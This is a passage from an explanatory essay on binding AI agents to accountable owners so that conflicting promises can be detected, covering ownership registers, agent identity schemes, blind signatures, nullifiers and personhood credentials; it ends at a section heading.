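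In the European Union, the public could search national ownership registers until November 2022, when the EU's highest court ruled that open access interfered too much with owners' privacy. Several countries closed their registers to the public soon afterwards. A 2024 directive requires member states to pass laws by July 2026 that give access to people with a legitimate interest. These include journalists, and people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. B might qualify, but an agent that wants to rent a machine within the next few seconds can't wait days for a registry to approve a request.

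Even if registers were complete, a seller could still use companies in different countries. If K1 belongs to a British company and K2 to an American one, B can see who owns the first but not the second, so it can't tell whether they have the same owner. B could refuse to deal with companies whose owners it can't see, just as it refuses promises that aren't in the log. But in 2026 that would mean refusing most American sellers.

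### When agents do the paperwork

Most methods of linking companies depend on people not bothering to hide the links. GAO's screening works because owners reuse phone numbers, and the California bus operator left the old business cards on the counter. Running ten companies with no visible connection used to take ten sets of invoices, emails and websites, and someone to keep them separate. An AI agent can do most of that work at very little cost, and it can also fill in a form that asks only for an email, a name and an address.

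Agents may even be able to control companies that have no owner. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law on limited liability companies allows this. A founder would sign an agreement committing the company to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Other scholars dispute that the law allows it. If it does, a search for the beneficial owner would end at the program, and there would be nobody to disqualify or prosecute for a broken promise.

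People own and help operate the businesses that AI systems run today. When Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025, people restocked the shelves and the company bore the losses. The ordinary risk is that a human owner uses agents to keep many companies going at once. Checks of identity documents and face scans make this harder, because a real person must come forward for each company, and one person who registers forty companies stands out. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director. To avoid notice, the owner would have to recruit and pay other people to lend their names, and trust them not to talk.

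## What would binding agents to organisations have to include?

Identity binding is a checkable link from an agent's identity to the principal answerable for it. It has to do more than attach a company name to each key, because an owner who recruits other people to register companies can put a respectable organisation behind every key and still make the double promise. Seven requirements follow from the ways a seller can evade identity binding, and no scheme on offer in late 2026 meets them all.

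### Naming an owner and ruling out other names

Let o(k) again be the real owner of key k, and ρ(k) the root identity that its credentials lead back to. Comparing roots can stand in for comparing owners only if both of these lines hold for any two keys:

ρ(k) = ρ(k′) implies o(k) = o(k′)

o(k) = o(k′) implies ρ(k) = ρ(k′)

If the top line holds, no two parties share a root, so the wrong party is never flagged. A party can't avoid a flag by switching names if the bottom line holds, because each party then has at most one root.

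Cryptography is good at preventing one agent from impersonating another. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose the ABCD framework, which ties an agent to a model, a pattern of behaviour, a key and a human owner. In a theorem on "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", they prove that somebody without an agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent. An impostor who uses the agent's identifier would have to forge its signature, and one who signs with a different identifier would be traced to whoever registered that identifier.

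Despite its name, the theorem does not rule out one party holding several identities. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only impersonation. They rely on blockchain registration fees to discourage people from creating identities in bulk, but a seller who needs just one extra identity will pay the fee.

The last line is harder to establish because it requires proof that something doesn't exist. A certificate can show that K2 belongs to a company, but not that the company's owner has no other company, just as a birth certificate names a mother without showing that she has no other children. Ruling out another company requires a complete list of companies and their owners, and someone to search it each time a new party applies.

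A buyer can also ask the seller to sign a statement that it has no other root identities or affiliates in the market. A dishonest seller will sign it anyway, but the contract can set a penalty for signing falsely. If the buyer later discovers a second identity, it can claim that penalty by showing that the statement was false, which is easier than proving which promise the seller broke and what the breach cost.

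### Seven requirements

The first requirement is the complete list. Each accountable party should get one root identity, and issuers should refuse to give it a second. Otherwise a company can register twice under slightly different spellings, or use two issuers that don't share records. Issuers need to share a list and ask for something an applicant can't easily obtain twice, such as its number in a national company register. Reid and colleagues suggest at most one root credential per person, but note that the usual checks, based on state documents, phone numbers or bank cards, are hard to scale.

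Every key that signs promises needs a signed link to the root. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to illustrate what happens without one. A household's AI system makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents to speed up the internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes, and nobody will admit to owning that agent.

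The root should sign the key, so that a cheat can't name a competitor as its principal. The key should also sign the root, because otherwise a company could claim a stranger's good record as its own.

One root per company is still not enough if the seller owns two companies, so the register also has to group roots under common control. Write γ(r) for the group that root r belongs to. The test becomes

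flag = (c ⊥ c′) and (γ(ρ(k)) = γ(ρ(k′))).

This version suits promises that cover a company's affiliates and promises about a single thing, such as machine 7. For a promise that covers only one company, the log should keep comparing roots.

The links also have to survive ordinary events that would otherwise erase a record. Hood handles key changes by giving each agent a permanent identifier, which the platform never reissues, and issuing renewable certificates under it. Company records need the same continuity. After a merger, the surviving root should take on both companies' histories and open promises. After a closure, the entry should stay in the register with the names of the people who controlled the company and of any business that took over its assets. If the owner sells the company, the register should show the date of the sale, so that A knows it is now dealing with a new owner.

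A seller could also promise the slot to A on one marketplace and to B on another. Under Hood's draft, each platform runs its own log by default, and a reader finds the right log from an address in the agent's founding document. B has no such address for an agent it has never heard of. The logs can stay separate, but B needs one lookup that takes a root and returns the promises of that root's whole group from every participating log.

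A fast seller could exploit the delay in such a lookup. If an entry takes at most λ to appear, B should log its own promise, wait longer than λ and search again before paying. Ramil and colleagues use a similar wait to stop an agent from acting on a permission its owner has just cancelled. In their example, large trades wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, while a cancellation takes effect after about 20 blocks, or four minutes.

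The root also has to lead to somebody who can be made to compensate victims. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can prove who is liable but "cannot compel restitution outside of pre-locked collateral". Without a deposit, or an owner whom a court can reach, the victim may prove that a company is liable and still recover nothing because it has no assets.

These measures work only if counterparties refuse promises from keys that aren't linked to an organisation. They may not do so voluntarily, because the harm can fall on someone else. Suppose a seller promises A not to supply A's competitors, then uses an unlinked key to offer to supply B, one of those competitors. B has no reason to ask who is behind the key, and may prefer not to know. Financial regulators solved a similar problem by making refusal compulsory. Since 2018, investment firms in the European Union have been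 barred from trading for a company that lacks a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for organisations. The number of codes roughly doubled in the year before the rule took effect.

### The two buyers again

Suppose the seller of machine 7 owns two companies, with root identities R1 and R2. K1 has a credential from R1, and K2 has one from R2. The seller works through two marketplaces, each with its own log, and all seven requirements are met.

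1. K1 promises Friday's slot to A on the first marketplace. A checks the link to R1, waits, finds no conflict and pays.
2. K2 offers the same slot to B on the second marketplace. B refuses to deal until K2 shows its link to R2.
3. B looks up R2. The register shows that the same verified person controls R1.
4. B searches every log for promises about machine 7 by either company, and finds the one to A.
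5. B keeps its money. Anyone can now check that one owner stands behind two incompatible promises.
6. The seller closes the second company and applies for a new root. The issuer adds the new root to the same group, and the record follows.

The seller can still pay a cousin to register a third company and hide who really controls it. Suppose the cousin charges $1,000 a year. The seller would lose $200 a year if a false promise of exclusivity earned $200 a quarter, but would make $19,000 a year if it earned $5,000 a quarter. The full scheme therefore makes a second name expensive and risky but not impossible, so the most valuable promises still need a bond.

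Removing one requirement at a time has very different effects on the two kinds of promise:

| Requirement removed | What the seller does | Friday's slot | "We supply nobody else in your industry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One root per party** | Registers the same company with a second issuer | B still finds A's promise by searching for machine 7 | Both roots look clean |
| **Signed link** | Names a rival as K2's principal | B still finds A's promise, but may blame the rival | Suspicion falls on the rival |
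| **Grouping by control** | Uses R1 for A and R2 for B | B still finds A's promise | Nothing connects the two promises |
| **Links that survive changes** | Closes R1's company and moves the machine to a new one | B still finds A's promise, but A has a claim on a closed company | The new company has promised A nothing |
| **One lookup** | Uses two marketplaces | B searches one log and misses A's promise | A and B each see one promise |
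| **Legal reach** | Keeps both companies empty | B sees the conflict and keeps its money | A proves the breach and collects nothing |
| **Refusal** | Offers B a discount to deal with a bare key and skip the log | B pays and finds the machine busy | A never hears about B |

For Friday's slot, B avoids paying in five of the seven cases because B can search for the machine's number. A market in numbered items could therefore start with a shared lookup and a rule that buyers must use it, then add delivery bonds to cover sellers the lookup misses. A promise about the seller's own conduct, however, fails if any requirement is missing, including the complete list of owners, which is the hardest to build.

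### What existing schemes supply

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system comes closest to a list of roots. Dozens of competing issuers worldwide assign the codes, but they share one database and check it for duplicates. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees them. Anyone can search the database for free. When a company merges or closes, its old entry can stay with a pointer to the successor.

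GLEIF has also developed a signed form, the verifiable LEI or vLEI. GLEIF authorises issuers to sign credentials for companies, and a company can have further credentials for people who act for it, such as its chief executive. A company could extend this chain to its AI agents. The software also protects key changes. Each time the holder adopts a key, it publishes the fingerprint of the next one, so a thief who steals the current key can't replace it with one they choose.

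The LEI database identifies parent companies from consolidated accounts, so a person who privately owns two small companies can truthfully report that neither has a parent company. The database then shows two unconnected entities, as in the two-buyer example. Coverage is also thin, with roughly three million codes worldwide.

Names based on internet domains are easier to get. In late 2025, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, opened a registry called Agent Name Service that ties an agent's certificate to a domain the agent's owner controls. This protects B from an agent that pretends to belong to a well-known company. It does little to stop that company, or anyone else, from buying another domain for a few dollars, and a stranger can buy a domain that its owner lets lapse.

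The Internet-Draft *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) extends the kind of certificate that websites use. A central authority certifies each organisation's certificate authority, which issues the organisation's agents certificates that are valid for an hour by default. Independent logs record the certificates. Sharif also tells counterparties to reject agents from organisations they haven't already approved, which comes close to the refusal requirement. But an organisation may run "one or more" certificate authorities, and the field that names a human principal is optional.

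Each APKI certificate also carries a trust score from 0 to 100, and the scoring rules show why the root matters so much. A security incident resets an agent's score to zero. A new agent can earn up to 20 points for its organisation's reputation, 20 for its own history and 60 for technical evidence about its software. A cheat who starts again under a new organisation could go from 0 to 60, which is enough for what Sharif calls "sensitive operations". The organisation's own authority normally calculates the score, although other organisations may lower it.

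*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that records the link between agents and their user on a blockchain. The user first passes an identity check, then proves that the check took place without publishing a name. This uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The system then creates a contract for the user, which is a small program that keeps a public list of the user's agents. Anyone who finds one of the agents can find the others, and removing an agent from the list doesn't erase the audit trail.

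The registration steps that Lin and colleagues describe don't check whether the user already has a contract. In one of their examples, the user identifier belongs to the sales division of a laptop retailer, so a company with five divisions might end up with five roots.

BAID also relies on more than keys. Before an agent acts, BAID scans its operator's face and proves that the agent is running the registered software, so stealing the key is not enough to impersonate the agent. Proving the face match, the configuration and one step of a conversation took about 87 seconds in total on an ordinary laptop chip, and the counterparty could check the result in less than a tenth of a second. An 87-second delay is acceptable for a large contract, but the face scan would be awkward for a company that runs forty copies of an agent overnight.

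Card networks approach the problem from the buyer's side. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop and both banks can see that an agent made the payment, and the cardholder's bank knows who the customer is. But one person can hold cards from several banks, and Agent Pay covers payments but not promises. For sellers, the networks have an older tool that fits better. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose banks have dropped them and of those merchants' main owners, and banks must check it before accepting a new merchant.

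The European Commission proposed the European Business Wallet in November 2025. It would give companies and public bodies a standard way to identify themselves, sign documents and share official records across the European Union. It would build on company registers, so it could provide a sound basis for identifying European sellers, but businesses could choose whether to use it.

All the schemes in the table below can link a key to something. None of them offers a search for promises across logs.

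| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | One root per party | Groups by control | Survives changes | Legal reach | Refusal of unlinked keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LEI and vLEI** | In use | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only in some financial markets |
| **Agent Name Service** | In use | No | No | While the owner keeps the domain | Weak | No |
| **APKI** | One person's draft, with an expiry date in October 2026 | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, among participants |
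| **BAID** | Prototype | No rule described | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| **ABCD** | Design on paper | No | No | Partly | Deposits only | No |
| **Card-network credentials** | In use | No | No | Partly | Yes, through banks | Yes, for payments |
| **European Business Wallet** | Proposed law | Planned | No | Planned | Planned | No |

Combining schemes would fill some of the gaps. A marketplace could require a vLEI and a bond from every seller, and ask each to declare companies under the same owner. It would still rely on sellers to declare those companies honestly wherever ownership registers are closed. Designs based only on blockchains are less developed. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, counted 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents, of which only two were final.

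### Should the law require it?

Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A national registry would list its owners and public keys, so a counterparty could check in milliseconds what a bank now spends days checking through phone calls and paperwork. An action without the A-corp's digital certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's, so counterparties would have a strong reason to insist on a certificate.

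Since the registry would record owners, it could also reveal that one person owned two A-corps. This matters because holding only the A-corp responsible is a weak deterrent. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems in charge to protect the A-corp's money, since they need it to pay for computing power. An owner who wants to take the profits and start again has no such reason to protect it, and would be responsible only for harm that the owner could reasonably have prevented.

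*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, makes a more modest proposal to give each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information that others need, for example whom to contact when it malfunctions. They think identifiers are most justified for systems that can have large effects, such as those that make financial transactions. Identifiers for instances would help a log reveal conflicting promises only if they also named the principal, because two copies of one seller's agent would have different identifiers.

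In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that a firm generally has to register before it can sue and be sued, and that this makes others willing to sign contracts with it. AI agents have no similar system, and Hadfield and Koh consider it essential to build one. One option they discuss is requiring every agent that enters into contracts to be registered to a person or organisation accountable for everything it does.

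They also raise a serious objection to that option. Few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control, and a user who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have no reliable way to limit what it does next. This objection is stronger against total liability than against registration, because a log only has to record whose promise it holds. Courts can decide separately what the principal owes, as they do when a human clerk makes a mistake.

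*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach with two levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard level also records the organisation responsible for the agent, its purpose, the data it may use and how independently it acts. Registration at this level brings legal protections. Only the standard level would help a reader of the log. The European Union already requires certain high-risk AI systems to be registered, but the requirement covers the systems and their providers, not the keys that sign promises.

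Reid and colleagues call principal binding and one root credential per person "foundational" controls against Sybil attacks, but state that their report makes no policy recommendations. They note that nobody has taken on the job of organising a widely trusted issuer, and suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best suited to it.

### Who pays, and who gets left out?

An LEI typically costs tens of dollars a year, which is trivial for a cloud company but a nuisance for a student who rents out one graphics card. This is still less of a burden than a fee on every key, because a company with forty copies of its agent needs only one root credential and can issue the rest itself. Marketplaces could also exempt small promises, in line with Chan and co-authors' view that identifiers matter most where the stakes are high.

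Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer of website certificates that became almost universal, as the closest model for agent credentials. Agent credentials could also be inexpensive, but they would be harder to issue. Software can check that somebody controls a domain, whereas checking that an applicant has never registered before requires reliable records of people and companies, which many countries don't have.

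Some honest parties, such as people without official documents, could not register at any price. Neither could people who run open-source agents at home, because commercial platforms have little reason to issue identities to agents they don't control. B could still buy Friday's slot from an unregistered seller who posts a full bond or accepts payment after delivery. But neither arrangement protects a buyer who is paying for exclusivity, so unregistered sellers would lose access to business that depends on trust in their conduct.

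A root that an issuer grants only once also makes mistakes hard to escape. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that has broken a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite economic models in which erasing some records improves the outcome, and others in which long favourable records lead buyers to concentrate on a few established sellers. Letting records expire after several years would address much of this, and a seller with a bad record still couldn't escape it early by changing its name.

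### Who controls the list?

Whoever issues roots can also revoke them. Sharif's draft requires the central authority to be able to revoke any organisation's authority within 60 seconds, which would soon cut off all of that organisation's agents. This power is useful after a break-in, but a government, or a company that competes with its own customers, could also use it to cut off a seller for other reasons.

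Many independent issuers would spread this power, but if they keep separate lists, a seller can register with two of them. The LEI system is a reasonable compromise, with competing issuers and one shared database. Public logs of every root issued or revoked would make abuse visible, and a seller should be able to appeal before losing its root, except in an emergency. Separating identification from permission would also help. A company expelled from a marketplace should keep its root, so that it can trade elsewhere and others can still find its record.

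No issuer has authority everywhere. A European wallet would provide no information about an American affiliate, and a judgment against a foreign company may be expensive or impossible to enforce. Buyers can partly compensate by treating a seller from a country with closed ownership records as only half identified and asking it for a larger bond. Honest sellers there would have to post larger bonds because of their government's choices, which is unfair, but it would also give them a reason to lobby for better records.

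Surveillance is the hardest objection to answer, because the scheme's most useful feature, a single search that returns everything a company has promised, would show competitors the company's customers, prices and plans. The search would also defeat the purpose of the W3C's advice to use a different name with each counterparty. BAID keeps the user's civil name private, but its public list still lets anyone follow all of that user's agents. States have long used identity systems for their own ends. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin state imposed legal surnames on its people in the fourth century BCE, which made them easier to tax and conscript.

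The lookup doesn't have to reveal that much, because B needs to know only whether the seller has already made a promise that conflicts with this one. A trusted operator could search the full records, answer yes or no, and disclose the seller's name only after finding a conflict. It would have to limit how many questions each buyer could ask, or a competitor could reconstruct the records one question at a time. The operator would still see all the records, which is the main reason to look for cryptographic methods that don't need one.

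## Can promises be linked to one principal without revealing who it is?

Yes, but somebody must first make sure each principal has only one secret number. Software can then turn that secret into a different pseudonym for each purpose. Two promises that a principal makes for the same purpose carry the same pseudonym, but outsiders can't connect its pseudonyms across purposes.

Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version, called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, to remedy the distrust of newcomers that arises when new names are free. An intermediary issues each person at most one pseudonym for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a set of support groups, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. People may still join under ordinary names, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who won't commit to a single name. In Friedman and Resnick's model, everybody therefore chooses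 a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they earn trust, and there is no entry fee to keep poor players out.

### A signature through an envelope

The intermediary has to sign a pseudonym without seeing it, so it uses a blind signature, which Friedman and Resnick explain using an envelope and carbon paper. For the seller of machine 7, it would work as follows.

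1. The seller makes a new key pair. It writes the public key, its future pseudonym, on a letter and seals the letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper.
2. It signs the outside of the envelope with its real name and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that this seller has never asked for a pseudonym in this marketplace. It then signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
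4. The seller gets the envelope back unopened, takes out the letter and shows it to buyers.

In software, multiplying by a random number does the job of the envelope. Suppose the intermediary signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again. The seller's pseudonym is 5. It picks the random number 2, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The intermediary signs 7 and returns 28. The seller divides by 2 and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, and that leaves a remainder of 5. The intermediary saw only 7 and 28. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

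The intermediary still learns when the seller obtained a pseudonym for this marketplace. If a new name starts trading an hour later, the intermediary can guess that it belongs to the seller. Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random length of time before using the pseudonym, although this would hide little in a marketplace that gains one seller a month.

With such a pseudonym, the log's ordinary test works because A and B both know the seller by the same key. But everyone else can also link the seller's promises in that marketplace into a single history. Friedman and Resnick recognised this problem when deciding how broad an arena should be. A name used for all online auctions builds a longer record than one used only for Beanie Baby auctions, but someone who sells sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name. Narrower arenas give more privacy, but the seller has to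 go back to the intermediary for each one.

### One secret, many tags

Newer schemes need only one visit to the issuer. Let s be the seller's secret, H a hash function and σ the scope, meaning the matter within which a party may hold only one identity.

1. The seller picks s at random and gives the issuer only its fingerprint, H(s). The issuer checks that the seller hasn't registered before and adds the fingerprint to a public list.
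2. To make a promise within scope σ, the seller computes a tag, t = H(s, σ).
3. The seller attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret whose fingerprint is on the list, and that the tag comes from that secret and this scope. The proof also covers the text of the promise, so nobody can attach it to a different one. It reveals neither s nor the seller's place on the list.
4. The buyer checks the proof and searches the log for the tag.

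Semaphore's *Circuits* describes open-source software that works in nearly this way. It calls the tag a nullifier. The same secret and scope always produce the same tag, while changing either one produces a tag that looks unrelated. The log's test becomes

flag = (c ⊥ c′) and (t = t′).

The result for Friday's slot depends on the scope:

| Scope | Tags on the promises to A and B | What a reader can tell |
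|---|---|---|
| **Machine 7, Friday, noon to six** | The same | One party sold the slot twice |
| **The counterparty** | Different | Nothing about common ownership |
| **The marketplace, for one year** | The same | One party sold the slot twice, and also made every other promise with that tag |

With the slot as the scope, switching from K1 to K2 no longer helps the seller, because the tag depends on s, not the key. An honest company can use a new key with every customer, as the W3C advises, and the log can still detect conflicts. An impostor who promises machine 7 produces a different tag, so the honest seller isn't blamed.

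Tags also help with exclusivity, which bonds and newcomer penalties handle badly. Suppose the scope is "exclusive supply to bakeries, fourth quarter". A seller that promises exclusivity to two bakeries, A and B, produces the same tag twice, which exposes the conflict without anyone having to notice a missing delivery or look up who owns which company. But the seller could also break its promise to A by supplying B without promising B anything. To catch this, every supply contract with a bakery would need a tag for the same scope, and B has little reason to insist on one.

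### Who chooses the scope?

The seller shouldn't choose how the scope of a promise is written. If it could write "machine 7, Friday" for buyer A and "Machine 07, Fri." for buyer B, the hash function would produce two unrelated tags. Each buyer has to work out the scope from a published rule and reject a proof for any other scope. For machine 7, the rule could use the data centre's own machine numbers and calendar.

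Overlapping scopes are harder. A might buy noon to six and B one to five, which are different scopes even though the times conflict. Requiring one tag for each hour solves this, since A's promise then has six tags and B's has four, each of which matches one of A's. Industries are harder to divide this way. If the seller promises A exclusivity among bakeries and B exclusivity among cafés, the two promises may conflict over a café that sells its own bread, but their tags will differ. A design guide from Ethereum says that scopes that are too broad let people link activity across services, while scopes that are too narrow defeat the purpose of the tag.

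Existing systems leave the choice to different people. According to *world-id-primitives 0.8.0*, the identity system World ID derives a tag, called a nullifier, from the user, the service requesting the proof and the action. This suits a service that wants one vote per person. But if A and B each request their own proof from the seller, they count as two services and get different tags, so the log itself would have to request the proof. human.tech's *Action IDs* describes a system that by default uses a single scope for all applications, which makes duplicates easy to find but gives up privacy between applications.

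In an early version of Semaphore, the contract's owner could add and disable scopes. A log operator with that power could help a seller by renaming Friday's scope between the two sales, so the naming rule has to be public and hard to change.

### Exposing people who spend a coin twice

A matching tag shows that one party made both promises, but not which party. Some schemes also reveal the offender, an idea that comes from digital cash. A digital coin is a string of data, so its owner can copy it and pay two shops with it. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) presents a coin that a person can spend once anonymously, but spending it twice reveals their identity.

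The coin contains many pairs of numbers. Each number looks random, but the two numbers in a pair combine to give the owner's account number. A shop picks one number from each pair for the owner to reveal, which tells the shop nothing about the account. If the owner spends the coin again, the second shop will almost certainly pick the other number from at least one pair, and the bank can then combine the two. With 40 pairs, the chance that both shops make identical choices is about one in a trillion. Finney explains in *Detecting Double Spending* that the owner showed identification when opening the account, so the bank knows whom the account number belongs to.

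*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) adapted the idea to logging in, letting users authenticate anonymously up to n times in each period. Setting n to one and replacing the period with a slot on machine 7 gives the rule a log needs.

Rate-limiting nullifiers are a more recent version, which blockchain developers use against spam. In the formulas from Vac's *RLN v1*, lightly simplified, each message comes with three numbers:

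x = H(message)

y = s + ax, where a = H(s, σ)

tag = H(a)

The first two numbers are a point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at s. It takes two points to determine the line. If s is 5 and the slope a is 3, a message with x = 2 gives y = 11, and one with x = 4 gives y = 17. Anyone who sees both can work out that the slope is 3 and that s is 11 − 3 × 2 = 5. The matching tags show which two points to use.

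If the secret controls a deposit, whoever calculates it can claim the money. Signing the second promise with another key would protect a seller's deposit in the Bitcoin scheme that Ruffing and colleagues designed, but it doesn't protect the deposit here.

The seller can still escape if it has two secrets. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose using rate-limiting nullifiers to pay for AI services anonymously. A customer deposits money, numbers its requests, and loses the deposit if it uses a number twice. The proposal doesn't stop a customer from making two deposits under two secrets, which is harmless when the only goal is payment. In a log of promises, however, the seller could use one secret for A and the other for B, and keep both deposits.

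### Linking or revealing?

Linking alone is a weak basis for a ban, because if a marketplace blacklists a seller's tag for this Friday's slot, the seller will have an unrelated tag for next Friday's. The marketplace could require a second tag that stays the same all year, but that would connect all the seller's promises there. In 2007, Patrick Tsang and colleagues proposed credentials that avoid this problem by having holders prove that none of the entries on a blacklist came from them. Proving this takes more computation as the blacklist gets longer.

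Revealing s makes a ban much easier to enforce, because anyone can then compute the seller's tags for every scope, past and future, and refuse new promises that carry them. But this is a severe penalty for an honest mistake. If the courier firm's two sub-agents accidentally promised the same van, anyone could compute the firm's tags and find all its earlier promises. Even fixing a typo in the promise to A would leak s if the firm signed the corrected version under the same scope, because the correction changes x.

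Camenisch and colleagues propose a compromise they call glitch protection. A service can always recognise a reused pass, but users who reuse passes only occasionally stay anonymous. The courier firm could then explain a first double-booking to both customers without exposing the rest of its business, but it would lose its anonymity if it kept double-booking.

Crapis and Buterin also separate offences that anyone can prove from those that somebody has to judge. Anyone who proves that a customer used a number twice can take the customer's main deposit. If a customer breaches the service's usage policy, the service can destroy a second deposit but can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent breaches. Both penalties work without anyone knowing the customer's name.

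A firm can also protect itself by keeping s on one central server instead of giving it to forty copies of its agent. The server can reject a second promise for the same slot, so the firm doesn't double-book by mistake, and a thief has fewer places to steal the secret from. *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) goes further by splitting a secret among several parties, who can make a tag only if all of them take part. The group shares one deposit and one limit. This could suit companies that make promises jointly, though it seems cumbersome for renting out a single afternoon.

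### One secret per person

All these schemes depend on an issuer that gives each party only one secret. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, propose relying on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. On one day each year, volunteers around the world would hold "pseudonym parties". Everyone who came would get a certificate and a hand stamp that takes days to wear off, without having to show identification. The certificate would allow one account on each participating website until the next year's parties.

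The organisers' server would never receive anyone's name, so it couldn't reveal one, but its data would show which accounts shared a certificate. Dishonest organisers could also print extra certificates for themselves. Ford and Strauss expected parties to cost about as much as elections, which cost $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries at the time.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe a more general version, proposed in response to AI systems that can pass for people online. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which the holder uses to create a separate pseudonym for each service. The issuer and the services can't connect the pseudonyms even if they work together. One use Adler and colleagues suggest is that the credentials could show that several AI agents have the same principal without naming it. Their example of where this could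 help is a bidder who invents several buyers and has them make low offers to convince a seller that an item is worth little.

Two features that protect privacy would make it harder for a log to catch conflicting promises. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful, and accept that each person could then hold a few credentials. That would still limit mass fake accounts, but the seller of machine 7 needs only two credentials to make conflicting promises. Friedman and Resnick instead proposed a single intermediary for each arena, chosen by auction and regularly audited. Separate pseudonyms for each service would also hide the sale of one slot on two marketplaces, unless the marketplaces agreed to use the same scope.

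### Five hundred hats

In March 2026, World, the network behind World ID, launched AgentKit, a tool that connects AI agents to verified people. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* describes a demonstration in which agents could claim 500 hats from an online shop, with a limit of one per verified person. People who created more agents didn't get more hats.

*I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, published in bykamo, describes how a developer obtained one. The developer made a key for the agent and approved it with the World ID app, and a public registry then recorded the agent's address next to the developer's nullifier. If the registry uses the same nullifier for all of a person's agents, a reader of a log could look up K1 and K2 and see whether they belong to the same person. This would be the closest thing in use to the missing owner function, o(k). It would hide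 the owner's name, but anyone could see which agents had the same owner.

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that each company using World ID also chooses whether to require a selfie, a government document or an iris scan. A log that accepted selfies would rely on a check that AI-generated images can increasingly defeat. Some services make proof optional. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains that its service gives agents with proof a browser that websites are less likely to block, but still serves paying agents without proof. An equivocation log would have to require proof with every promise, because a seller making two conflicting promises would otherwise leave it off the second.

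### Lost, guessed and rented secrets

People lose secrets, and replacing one can give its owner a clean record. In version 2.0 of World ID, a person who reported a lost or stolen identity could scan their eyes again and get a new one. The new identity produced new nullifiers, so every application treated the person as a new user. People could do this once every 14 days, which would have let a cheat return under a new identity each time. Version 4.0, released in April 2026, introduced accounts that support recovery and key changes, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. This should let people replace a key without starting again as a new user.

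A company could avoid the problem by computing its tags from something it can't lose, such as its registration number. But registration numbers aren't secret, so anyone could hash every Legal Entity Identifier with Friday's scope in seconds and see which one matched the tag. The Ethereum guide describes a defence in which a committee of servers holds shares of an additional secret key. The servers help to compute each tag without seeing the registration number, and limit how many requests anyone can make. The same number always produces the same tag, even after the company loses its computers. However, enough committee members working together could compute everyone's tags, and nobody could make a promise while the committee was offline.

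Renting an identity is harder to prevent. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend their real identities, but Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass checks on behalf of bots. Narrow scopes reduce what a lender gives up. Somebody who never sells computing time loses nothing by making a tag for Friday's slot on the seller's behalf. The two promises then have different tags, so neither person's secret leaks. If the lender charges $20 and the second sale brings in $100, the seller keeps $80.

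A similar trade already exists in access to AI models. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation into resellers who pool access keys, some of which they get by abusing free trials or using stolen credit cards. Adler and colleagues recommend making credentials expire or regularly asking holders to verify themselves again. This helps against permanent sales, but it may miss a loan for a single promise, which could last only a minute.

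### Counting companies

Unlike a person, a company has no single body that can attend a party or be scanned. If the issuer gives one secret to each company, someone who owns two companies has two secrets. If it gives one to each person, a company with fifty employees can choose among fifty secrets.

A marketplace could instead require a tag from the person who controls each company. Two companies with the same owner would then produce matching tags, and buyers wouldn't need to know the owner's name. This would be useful in countries that keep ownership records closed. But the issuer would still need much the same list of owners as any scheme that binds agents to organisations, because cryptography can hide such a list from the public but can't produce one.

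### Suing an anonymous seller

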